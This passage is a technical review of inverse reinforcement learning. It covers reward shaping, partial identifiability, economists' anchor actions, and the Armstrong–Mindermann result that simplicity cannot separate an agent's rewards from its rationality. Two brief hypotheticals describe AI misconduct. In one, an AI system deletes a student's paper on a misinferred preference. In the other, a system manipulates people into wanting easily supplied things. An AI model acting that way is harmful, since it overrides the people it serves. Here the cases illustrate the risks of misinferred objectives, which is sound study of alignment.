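Rawat and Rust describe another objection, which Ziebart and colleagues made in 2010. Maximum margin assumes that the observed behaviour is clearly better than every alternative, but real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor. Their alternative, *maximum entropy*, starts with features of the agent's behaviour, such as the distance a driver covers on main roads. Of all the policies that would produce the observed totals of these features, it picks the most random. This policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. The reward function is a weighted sum of the features, and the same calculation gives the weights. When the researchers applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back. That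 is good evidence about how the drivers choose their routes, but any other reward function that gives the same policy would have made the same predictions.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir showed that the maximum-margin reward function is also the most probable one for a Bayesian who initially expects most rewards to be zero. The rule for choosing among reward functions therefore acts as a prior over objectives, and the quality of the conclusion depends on that prior. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Shehab, Tercan and Ozay find no general agreement on which rule to use. Their example is an agent that moves from A to B, perhaps because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

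### Potential shaping

There is a recipe for producing reward functions that fit as well as the true one. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Give every state any number we like, called its *potential* and written Φ(s), except that states where everything ends get a potential of zero. Then define a new reward function:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

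Each step now earns the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the agent goes from s₀ to s₁ and then to s₂. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts Φ(s₁). Since the second step's reward counts only γ times as much, the two cancel. The same happens at every state along the way, so after n steps the total is

(discounted sum of R′) = (discounted sum of R) + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

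Φ(sₙ) is zero if the agent has reached an end state, and γⁿ shrinks to zero if it goes on for ever. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't change where it started. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

In a chain of three states, A, B and Goal, with γ = 0.9, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching Goal and nothing otherwise. Setting Φ(B) to 5 and the other potentials to zero changes the reward for the step from A to B to 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for the step from B to Goal to 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. The return from A is 0.9 both before the change (0 + 0.9 × 1) and after it (4.5 + 0.9 × (−4)).

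| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| B to Goal | 1 | −4 |
| Staying at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 |

With the shaped rewards, the agent still walks straight through B to Goal, although someone who read those rewards as feelings would think it loved B and hated Goal. If it stayed at B for ever, it would lose 0.5 a turn, a discounted total of 5, which is worse than the 4 it loses by going on. It also gains nothing by walking back to A to collect the reward for reaching B again, because a round trip from A scores 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0. Without the penalty for leaving B, the agent would go back and forth for ever, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to clean it up again.

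Engineers use shaping to reward a learning agent for progress without changing which policy is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), by Ng and colleagues, proves that the optimal policy is preserved when the added reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. It also proves that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

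### What the data leave open

The two reward functions for the chain might describe two different agents, or one agent in two notations. That depends on whether any evidence could separate them, and on what we want the answer for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, built a framework for both questions. A data source is a function f that turns the true reward function into what an observer would see with unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data will ever separate R₁ from R₂. The reward function is then only *partially identifiable*. A use is another function, g, that turns a reward function into whatever we want from it, such as a policy or a prediction. The data are good enough for the use if

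f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. So ambiguity does harm only when the use separates reward functions that the data cannot.

Suppose the data are the shopkeeper's policy in town. Someone standing in for him there can use any reward function that fits, since giving correct change is optimal under all of them. Someone who wants to know what he would do at the railway station can't use just any of them, because the commercial and honest reward functions imply different behaviour there. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish between using IRL to imitate an expert, where the inferred preferences needn't be the expert's real ones, and using it to understand the expert's motives, where they must be.

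Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible given several kinds of data. One kind is the policy of a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, which chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value. Another is a person's comparisons of *trajectories*, which are recorded sequences of states and actions.

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward function that the data can't detect |
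|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal agent | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible results of the same action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential for every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can't reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of trajectories | Only changes to impossible steps |

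An optimal agent reveals the least about its reward function. It reveals even less if the observer sees only its trajectories, because these don't show how it would act in situations it avoids. For example, a good shopkeeper is never shunned, so he never shows how much he would mind it. The mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational agent are informative because it makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot.

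Comparing fragments can distinguish the two reward functions for the chain. Suppose we ask the agent whether it prefers the step from A to B or the step from B to Goal. If its choices follow the Boltzmann formula, with value measured in units of reward, an agent with the original rewards of 0 and 1 would pick the step to Goal 73% of the time. An agent with the shaped rewards of 4.5 and −4 would pick it about once in 5,000 questions. Comparing whole trips from A would not distinguish the reward functions, because every whole trip has the same return under both.

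Noisy answers reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who answers by the same formula picks the better of two fragments 73% of the time if it is better by 1 and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. Someone who never made a mistake would pick it every time in both cases, so their choices would show which fragment is better but not by how much. The order isn't enough where chance is involved, since an agent may have to choose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

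People may also judge fragments differently than the theorem assumes. Someone asked about the step from A to B may rate it higher because it leads closer to Goal. Her answers would then include a potential of their own, which would bring back the ambiguity.

### When the dynamics change

A reward function that produces the right behaviour in one environment can produce the wrong behaviour in another. Suppose the agent in A can also take a detour that reaches Goal in three steps instead of two, through states with zero potential. Under both reward functions, the detour is worth 0.81 and the route through B is worth 0.9, so the agent still goes through B. Then someone locks the door between A and B, so that going forward leaves the agent in A. Under the original reward function, going forward is now worth nothing, so the agent takes the detour.

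Under the shaped reward function, what the agent does depends on whether the observer assigned rewards to transitions or to actions in each state. If the observer assigned them to transitions, the 4.5 belongs to the step from A to B, which the locked door prevents. Pushing on the door scores 0, and the agent takes the detour. But if the observer recorded 4.5 as the reward for going forward in A, the agent collects it at every push. Pushing for ever is worth 45, so the agent never leaves the door.

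Economists and many IRL researchers write rewards as functions of a state and an action. In that form, the potential of the next state has to be averaged over the transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that if those probabilities change, the average taken over the old ones no longer cancels. Reward functions that were indistinguishable before the change can then predict different behaviour.

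Scoring transitions doesn't solve the problem if outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a path leads to a meadow or a swamp with equal probability, and both give a reward of 1. An agent would make the same choices if the meadow gave 101 and the swamp −99, because the average is still 1. If the path later floods and always leads to the swamp, an agent with the first reward function would take it, but an agent with the second may well avoid it.

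Skalse and colleagues prove this as a theorem. For any scores assigned to the actions whose transition probabilities change, some reward function gives exactly those average scores in the new environment and is indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment. The theorem covers anything an observer could compute from the values of the agent's actions, including the policies of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. It depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Like the bounds of Bellot and colleagues, it concerns what can be guaranteed from behaviour alone. A sensible prior would give little weight to −99 for the swamp, but the observer would then be relying on the prior rather than on the agent's behaviour.

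### Watching the agent in several places

An observer can deliberately change the environment to expose differences between reward functions. Amin and Singh imagine a psychologist who studies a mouse by putting it in one maze after another. They prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can recover the reward function, except for its zero point and unit, using a number of environments that grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem.

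The shop shows how so few experiments can be enough. Suppose that each day of cheating gets the shopkeeper shunned with probability q, and count a shunned day as zero. Cheating every day is then worth y/(0.1 + 0.9q), compared with 10x for honest trade. If x is positive, he cheats when

y/x > 1 + 9q

In town q is 1, and at the station it is 0. A shopkeeper who is honest in town and cheats at the station must have a ratio y/x between 1 and 10. The observer next tries a place where q is 0.5. If the shopkeeper is honest there, the ratio is at most 5.5, and if he cheats it is at least 5.5. Each new place halves the range, so after ten more it is less than 0.01 wide. The commercial shopkeeper, whose ratio is 1.4, would switch to cheating when q falls below about 0.044.

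Changing an agent's environment is much easier when it is a maze than when the agent is a shopkeeper who must be moved through a dozen towns. The shopkeeper would also have to know how fast gossip travels in each town, or his choices would reflect his mistaken beliefs. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter with a fixed set of environments can do nearly as well as any plan by choosing the environment that looks most informative each time. Amin and colleagues add that even cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person can help a robot learn the reward function, does not resolve the ambiguity if the two share only one task.

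When the agent's choices are noisy in the maximum-entropy way, observing it in two environments can be enough to determine its rewards up to a constant. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved this in 2021 for environments whose transition probabilities differ sufficiently. Counting unknowns makes the result plausible. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards. Observing the agent in one environment determines them except for one unknown number per state, the potential. A second environment adds ten more unknowns, but both sets must give the same 30 rewards. That gives 30 equations in 20 unknowns, and if the environments differ enough, only a constant remains undetermined.

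A change in patience can also distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones, because shaping cancels out only at the discount factor it was built for. In the chain with γ = 0.5, an agent with the original rewards still goes from B to Goal, since 1 is better than nothing. An agent with the shaped rewards stays at B, because going on is worth −4 and staying is worth −0.5/(1 − 0.5) = −1. Rawat and Rust cite work by Yao and colleagues (2024) showing that experts with different planning horizons reveal both their rewards and their discount factors. This requires the experts to have the same rewards, which an observer would have to know by some other means.

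### The same problem in economics

Economists had studied much of this under another name. In a *dynamic discrete choice* model, a person repeatedly chooses among a few options, and each choice affects what comes later. A standard example is John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine. The person always takes the best option, but knows things that the observer doesn't, such as a worrying noise from the engine. The model represents this private knowledge by adding a random term, called a shock, to each option's reward, so the choices look random to the observer.

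Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this model gives exactly the same choice probabilities as maximum-entropy IRL if the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution. In the IRL version, the agent has no private knowledge and acts randomly because it gets a bonus for doing so. No record of states and actions could show which explanation is true. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more believable, since it isn't clear why anyone should care how random their own policy is.

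The two fields also found the same limit. The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that choices in such a model determine the rewards only up to a potential for each state, and Cao and colleagues proved it for maximum-entropy IRL in 2021. One of the reward functions that always fits is simply

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

A shopkeeper who gives correct change 90% of the time would get a reward of −0.11 for correct change and −2.30 for short change. These rewards make every state worth exactly zero to him, including being shunned, so he has no reason to consider the future. This amounts to saying that he wanted to do just what he did. Yet *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward function still gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.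 It is therefore sufficient for someone who only wants to compare ways of running the shop in the same town.

### Anchor actions

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action, called the *anchor action*, in every state. In the bus example, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is known from the invoice. Because the ambiguity comes from one unknown potential per state, knowing one reward per state is just enough to remove it.

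Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialized fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading. Suppose, for example, that stopping is final and worth 0, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, and that 10% of readers stop before chapter 5 and 20% of the rest before chapter 6. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the value of reaching a chapter is minus the logarithm of the probability of stopping before it, which gives 2.30 for chapter 5 and 1.61 for chapter 6. Reading chapter 5 must be worth log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 more than stopping. Of that, 0.9 × 1.61 = 1.45 comes from the chance to go on to chapter 6, and the remaining 0.75 is the reward for chapter 5 itself.

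But stopping might be worth 1, because these readers have other things they would rather do. Then the reward for chapter 5 is 0.85, and the model fits the same 10% and 20% perfectly. Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which choices the model can describe. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and may give wrong predictions once the environment changes. Both descriptions are accurate, but the warning matters more to someone who wants to know a person's motives. The anchor is knowledge about what the person wants, and it has to come from somewhere other than their choices.

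The information needed to choose among reward functions that fit the same behaviour can sometimes come from other data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the known reward of a single anchor action with a known average reward over the actions in each state. In medicine, for instance, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply that average, so no one would have to guess the reward of a particular treatment.

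### Restricting the form of the reward

Another way to narrow the candidates is to assume that rewards have a simple structure, such as depending only on the state in which the agent arrives. This assumption allows the original rewards in the chain but rules out the shaped ones, which give 4.5 for moving from A to B and −0.5 for staying at B, even though the agent ends up in B both times.

*Adversarial IRL* (Fu et al., 2018) uses a related restriction. It trains a network to tell an expert's steps from a learner's, and splits the network's score into a reward and a potential, in the hope that the reward will carry over to new environments. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. It learned to crawl when trained with the separated reward, but failed completely when trained by a method without the split.

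Kang shows that the guarantee for the split holds only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the result of each action is certain, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. The crawling robot is evidence that the method can work when these conditions aren't all perfectly met, but it doesn't show that the learned reward is the true one.

Shehab and colleagues consider agents whose rewards may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because a new potential can enter at every step. They give an efficient algorithm for finding the explanation with the fewest reward changes, and they also try to build the rewards from as few features as possible. Preferring simple rewards is sensible, but it can still select the wrong one. In the shop example, the honest reward function was about as simple as any other, and it would have been wrong for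 the commercial shopkeeper.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Rawat and Rust cite economists who show that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Suppose the agent gets an extra reward of 0.2 for each turn it stays at B, with γ back at 0.9. Under the original rewards, staying for ever is now worth 2 and going to Goal is worth 1. Under the shaped rewards, staying is worth −3 and going is worth −4. Both reward functions predict that the agent will stay, because the extra reward doesn't change the transitions and the potentials still cancel. They could give different predictions for the locked door because it changed the transitions.

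Even these predictions assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a completely accurate model of this for people, who discount the future unevenly and are often wary of risk. A wrong model can lead to a wrong reward function even with unlimited data.

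## Agents whose rationality is unknown

A chess player who loses every game may be a poor player who wants to win, or a skilled one who wants to lose, perhaps because her opponent is her six-year-old nephew. An observer will conclude that she wants to lose if he assumes she is good at getting what she wants, and that she is bad at chess if he assumes she wants to win.

IRL researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that people choose well, apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without such an assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function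 together explain an observed policy π if

p(R) = π

A planner maps reward functions to policies. Even if an observer already knows an agent's policy π, meaning what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function fits π under some planner. This is because one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives. If the town shopkeeper trades honestly, an observer who knows that he acts optimally can rule out a reward of 200 for cheating and 10 for honest trade, but an observer who knows nothing about his planner can't rule out any reward function.

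### Why more environments do not help

Moving the shopkeeper from town to town narrowed down his rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee that an inferred reward function carries over to new places, even when the observer hasn't fully identified it. But such results assume that the observer knows how the agent chooses actions to pursue its rewards. If a shopkeeper always chooses what best serves his goals, and he is honest in town but cheats at the station, he must be commercial. If he doesn't always choose that well, he could be an honest man who makes mistakes because the noise of the trains confuses him.

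The chess player raises the same difficulty. Suppose she can checkmate in one move. If she misses it, she may be a poor player or she may be avoiding a win. If she plays it, she may have wanted to win, or she may have wanted to lose and failed to see that the move ended the game. A planner can be any function, including one that is competent in some positions and hopeless in others. We can also treat all the towns and chess positions as one large environment, and the one-line proof still applies.

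Assuming that an agent plans in the same way everywhere isn't enough to identify its objective. The assumption rules out a man who is muddled only by trains, but as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward R behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimizes −R in every environment.

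No evidence can resolve this underdetermination, and it matters because someone may act on the inferred preferences. A coach, for example, has to decide whether to help the chess player win or lose. In physics, this kind of underdetermination would hardly matter. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer could use either because their predictions are the same.

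Amin and colleagues treated any difference between reward functions that never affects behaviour as only a difference in representation. That is reasonable as long as the planner stays fixed. It fails here because the coach, whose planner differs from the player's, will use his own skill to pursue whatever reward function he attributes to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how badly such a helper could do. *Regret* is the difference between the best return available under the true reward function and the return that a policy earns. Using a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they state that for every policy π the helper might follow,

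max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever the helper does, some reward function will make its regret at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the coach can only help the player win or help her lose, and that the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. The worst possible regret is 2, and a coach who commits to either choice could incur it. If he tosses a coin, he scores 0 on average, so his regret is 1 whatever she wants, and no other odds guarantee a lower regret. A coach who guesses that chess players want to win will usually do much better than this, but that guess doesn't come from her moves.

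### Explanations that fit too easily

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work for planners and reward functions. They start with three explanations they call *degenerate*, which fit any policy. The table adds them to the two ordinary explanations of the chess player.

| Explanation | What the planner does | Reward function |
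|---|---|---|
| Poor player who wants to win | Tries to win, with many blunders | 1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| Player who wants to lose | The same, with the sign of the reward reversed | −1 for a win, 1 for a loss |
| Indifferent planner | Makes these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy planner | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other |
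| Anti-greedy planner | Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she actually makes, 0 for any other |

In the indifferent explanation, all the information is in the planner, and the agent wants nothing. In the greedy explanation, all the information is in the reward function, and she is perfectly rational because she wanted to make exactly the moves she made. The anti-greedy explanation negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy one, so she hates every move she makes and always does what she hates most.

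To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of something. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A program can print that pair, apply p to R to get the policy π, and then wrap π in any of the three degenerate forms. The extra steps need very little code, so

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair) + c

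where c is a small number. The degenerate explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

The same reasoning applies to a sensible explanation and its opposite. If we define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. The two differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple, and we can't use simplicity to determine whether the chess player wants to win or to lose.

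Other measures of simplicity seem to do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the greedy explanation. Its planner would otherwise have to run the whole policy again for each possible move, but a short addition lets it recognize this kind of reward function and run the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone doesn't exclude the indifferent explanation, whose reward function is zero, and limiting the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would still allow an explanation that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

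### What is proved and what is argued

These results depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other explanation takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the steps that produce the degenerate pairs are short. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. Still, in ordinary languages these steps take a loop and a few minus signs, so the assumption is easy to believe.

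Even a small constant c can allow a strong preference between two explanations that are "about equally simple". If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But the bits saved by leaving out two minus signs are not evidence of what anyone wants, and a language with a shorter word for "minimize" than for "maximize" would favour the opposite answer.

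Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the *sensible* explanation of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this as a conjecture, because a formal definition of "sensible" would nearly solve the problem. They have three arguments for it:

- A sensible explanation has to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to contain such details.
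- People disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and individuals change their answers when someone asks the questions in a different order. Choosing one sensible explanation therefore takes information that isn't in the policy.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without finding one.

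The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* in 2018. One reviewer objected that the paper's complexity assumption was strong and unjustified, but found the authors' reply convincing. The same reviewer thought that the regret bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' theorem and that the result about simplicity was the real contribution. Another complained that a paper about human irrationality included no experiments on humans.

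The third argument for the conjecture seems weak, since people have also taken a very long time to find some simple things. But much of the result holds without the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were as simple as the degenerate ones, preferring simplicity would give us no good reason to choose it over them or over its own negation. If the conjecture is true, preferring simplicity would lead us towards the wrong answer.

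### How people manage anyway

People regularly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* because nobody can derive them from behaviour alone, and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that statements about what *is* do not imply what *ought* to be.

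Bayes' rule shows where such an assumption enters. The probability of a policy, given a reward function, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners p. Without the prior P(p), the left side has no value. The observer of the two shopkeepers was already using such a prior when she gave an honest man a 0.9 chance of giving a tourist correct change and a commercial one a 0.1 chance. She was assuming that shopkeepers mostly act in ways that suit their aims. Now suppose that some shopkeepers are perverse, and treat a tourist as a normal shopkeeper with the opposite motive would. A perverse commercial shopkeeper then gives her correct change 90% of the time. Starting from even odds, the table shows the odds of honest to commercial after each tourist gets the right change.

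| Share of shopkeepers who are perverse | One tourist | Two tourists | Any number of tourists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | No limit |
| 1% | 8.3 to 1 | 45 to 1 | Never more than 99 to 1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

An observer who thinks perversity is as likely as good sense learns nothing about tourists' objectives, however many tourists they watch. But a fairly weak assumption against perversity is enough to learn a great deal. If the observer gives perversity a probability of 1%, the odds change almost as much as before, though no amount of further evidence of this kind can raise them above 99 to 1.

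Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) provide some evidence about how far people share such assumptions in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They showed people maps of an imaginary neighbourhood with doughnut shops, a noodle shop and a vegetarian café. On one map, a character heads for the café by the shortest route but goes into a doughnut shop along the way. On another, a character reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

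One computer model uses *hyperbolic discounting* to explain why an agent plans to resist a temptation and then gives in. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward at delay d by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the two are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of mind and takes a route past a doughnut shop, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given the route, the model calculates the probability of many combinations of desires, beliefs, impatience and random error.

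Participants who knew that the character had chosen the café before, 120 in all, rated explanations of these routes. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the character gave in to temptation or avoided it. Two smaller groups who lacked that background wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested, for example, that the character didn't know about a nearer doughnut shop or wrongly thought the noodle shop was open. The three most likely kinds of explanation for each route were the same for the model and the participants.

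In the last and most revealing experiment, a character chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once, taking the long way round to the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed, give or take 7 points. Evans and colleagues correctly note that most people didn't just infer that the character preferred what it chose most often, but a near-even split is poor evidence of a *shared* assumption. People seem to agree that temptation exists and that shops can be unexpectedly closed, but disagree about how much weight to give these factors. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's view fairly well, since they treat people's agreement as evidence of shared assumptions and their disagreement as evidence that those assumptions are complex.

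Their further claim, that people don't learn these assumptions from observation, is harder to test. A child hears her parents explain that the baby is crying because he is tired, not because he hates her. She could learn a lot about planners this way, but only if she already assumes that her parents usually mean what they say. She also knows some of her own wishes and mistakes without watching herself, and can suppose that other people are like her. That supposition is a version of the principle of charity.

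Agreement wouldn't show that the assumptions are correct either. A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. We might say that a man who drinks coffee every morning would prefer not to, and drinks it only because he can't wake up without it. We might equally say that people who have never tried heroin really want it, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it, and that they are mistaken to avoid it. Most of us accept the first story and reject the second, but not because the first predicts behaviour better.

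Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar ambiguity about manipulation. Someone sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. She may still be rational and now want it, or her wishes may be unchanged and the advertisement may have overridden her planner. A system that favours the first explanation even slightly may gain by making people want things that are easy to supply.

Evidence from inside the agent could help. In one published example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice keeps betting too. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. If we could inspect her reasoning, we might see whether she relied on the cards or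 on Bob's confidence, and whether she bet when she expected to win or to lose. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that would require further assumptions.

### When the model of choice is wrong

An observer who assumes the wrong model of how an agent plans can infer the wrong objective. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long things take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. An observer who explained the delay by hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helpful AI system with that belief might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

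In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) determined how wrong the standard models of choice can be before they lead to the wrong reward function, assuming unlimited data. They used two standards of success. The weaker requires the inferred reward function to make the same policies optimal as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

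| Assumed model of choice | Errors that still leave the right optimal policies | Errors that still leave the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | Fails even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong degree of randomness |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |
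| Any of these, with the wrong discount factor or transitions | None | None |

The Boltzmann-rational model does better because its user can treat the agent's most frequent action as its best one, without knowing exactly how often the agent makes mistakes. Assuming the wrong degree of randomness doesn't change the inferred ranking of actions, because halving the randomness has the same effect on choices as doubling all the rewards, which keeps them in the same order. But the ranking will be wrong for people whose most frequent action is a mistake. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes she didn't will appear to want to smoke.

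*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the observer's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the transitions.

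Potential shaping explains why. In the chain from A through B to Goal, suppose an observer thinks that γ is 0.9 when it is 0.91. Giving B a potential of 1,000 changes the reward for the step from A to B to 900 and the reward for the step from B to Goal to −999. With γ at 0.9, the trip is still worth 900 − 0.9 × 999 = 0.9, so these rewards fit an agent who goes to Goal. With γ at 0.91, the trip is worth 900 − 0.91 × 999, or about −9, so an agent with these rewards would rather stay at A and receive nothing.

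Small errors in the observed policy can do as much damage. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent has only two actions. It will choose the first 50.5% of the time if that action is better by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if it is worse by 0.02. An observer whose figures are off by one percentage point can therefore infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward function has this weakness. It remains even when the reward function has large values, since most of the reward may be shaping that never influences a choice.

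These are worst cases, and a sensible prior would make a potential of 1,000 very unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of the bad results, provided the true one is still in the set. In their longer study, they cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of choice can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors get smaller as the models improve.

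An observer can learn more about a person's objectives from irrational behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer models the irrationality correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with rewards of different sizes in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which reward is larger. An observer who assumed the optimist was rational would misinterpret the same move.

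### Learning biases and preferences together

The model of Evans and colleagues could detect only the biases they had built into it. In 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the unknown planner from data instead, representing it with a neural network designed to imitate planning. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with some randomness.

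Because the impossibility result rules out learning both the planner and the rewards from behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues tried two extra assumptions. In one version, the network learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. In the other version, it had no known rewards but started out as a nearly optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum true reward an optimal agent collected when pursuing the inferred rewards.

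| Method | True reward collected, average of all demonstrators | Actions predicted correctly, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67% | 61% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without the assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal, the network was the best at predicting the demonstrators' actions but inferred almost nothing about their rewards, with the same reward score of 2.6% for all 12. We would expect this if the network had put everything it learned into the planner and nothing into the rewards, as in the indifferent explanation.

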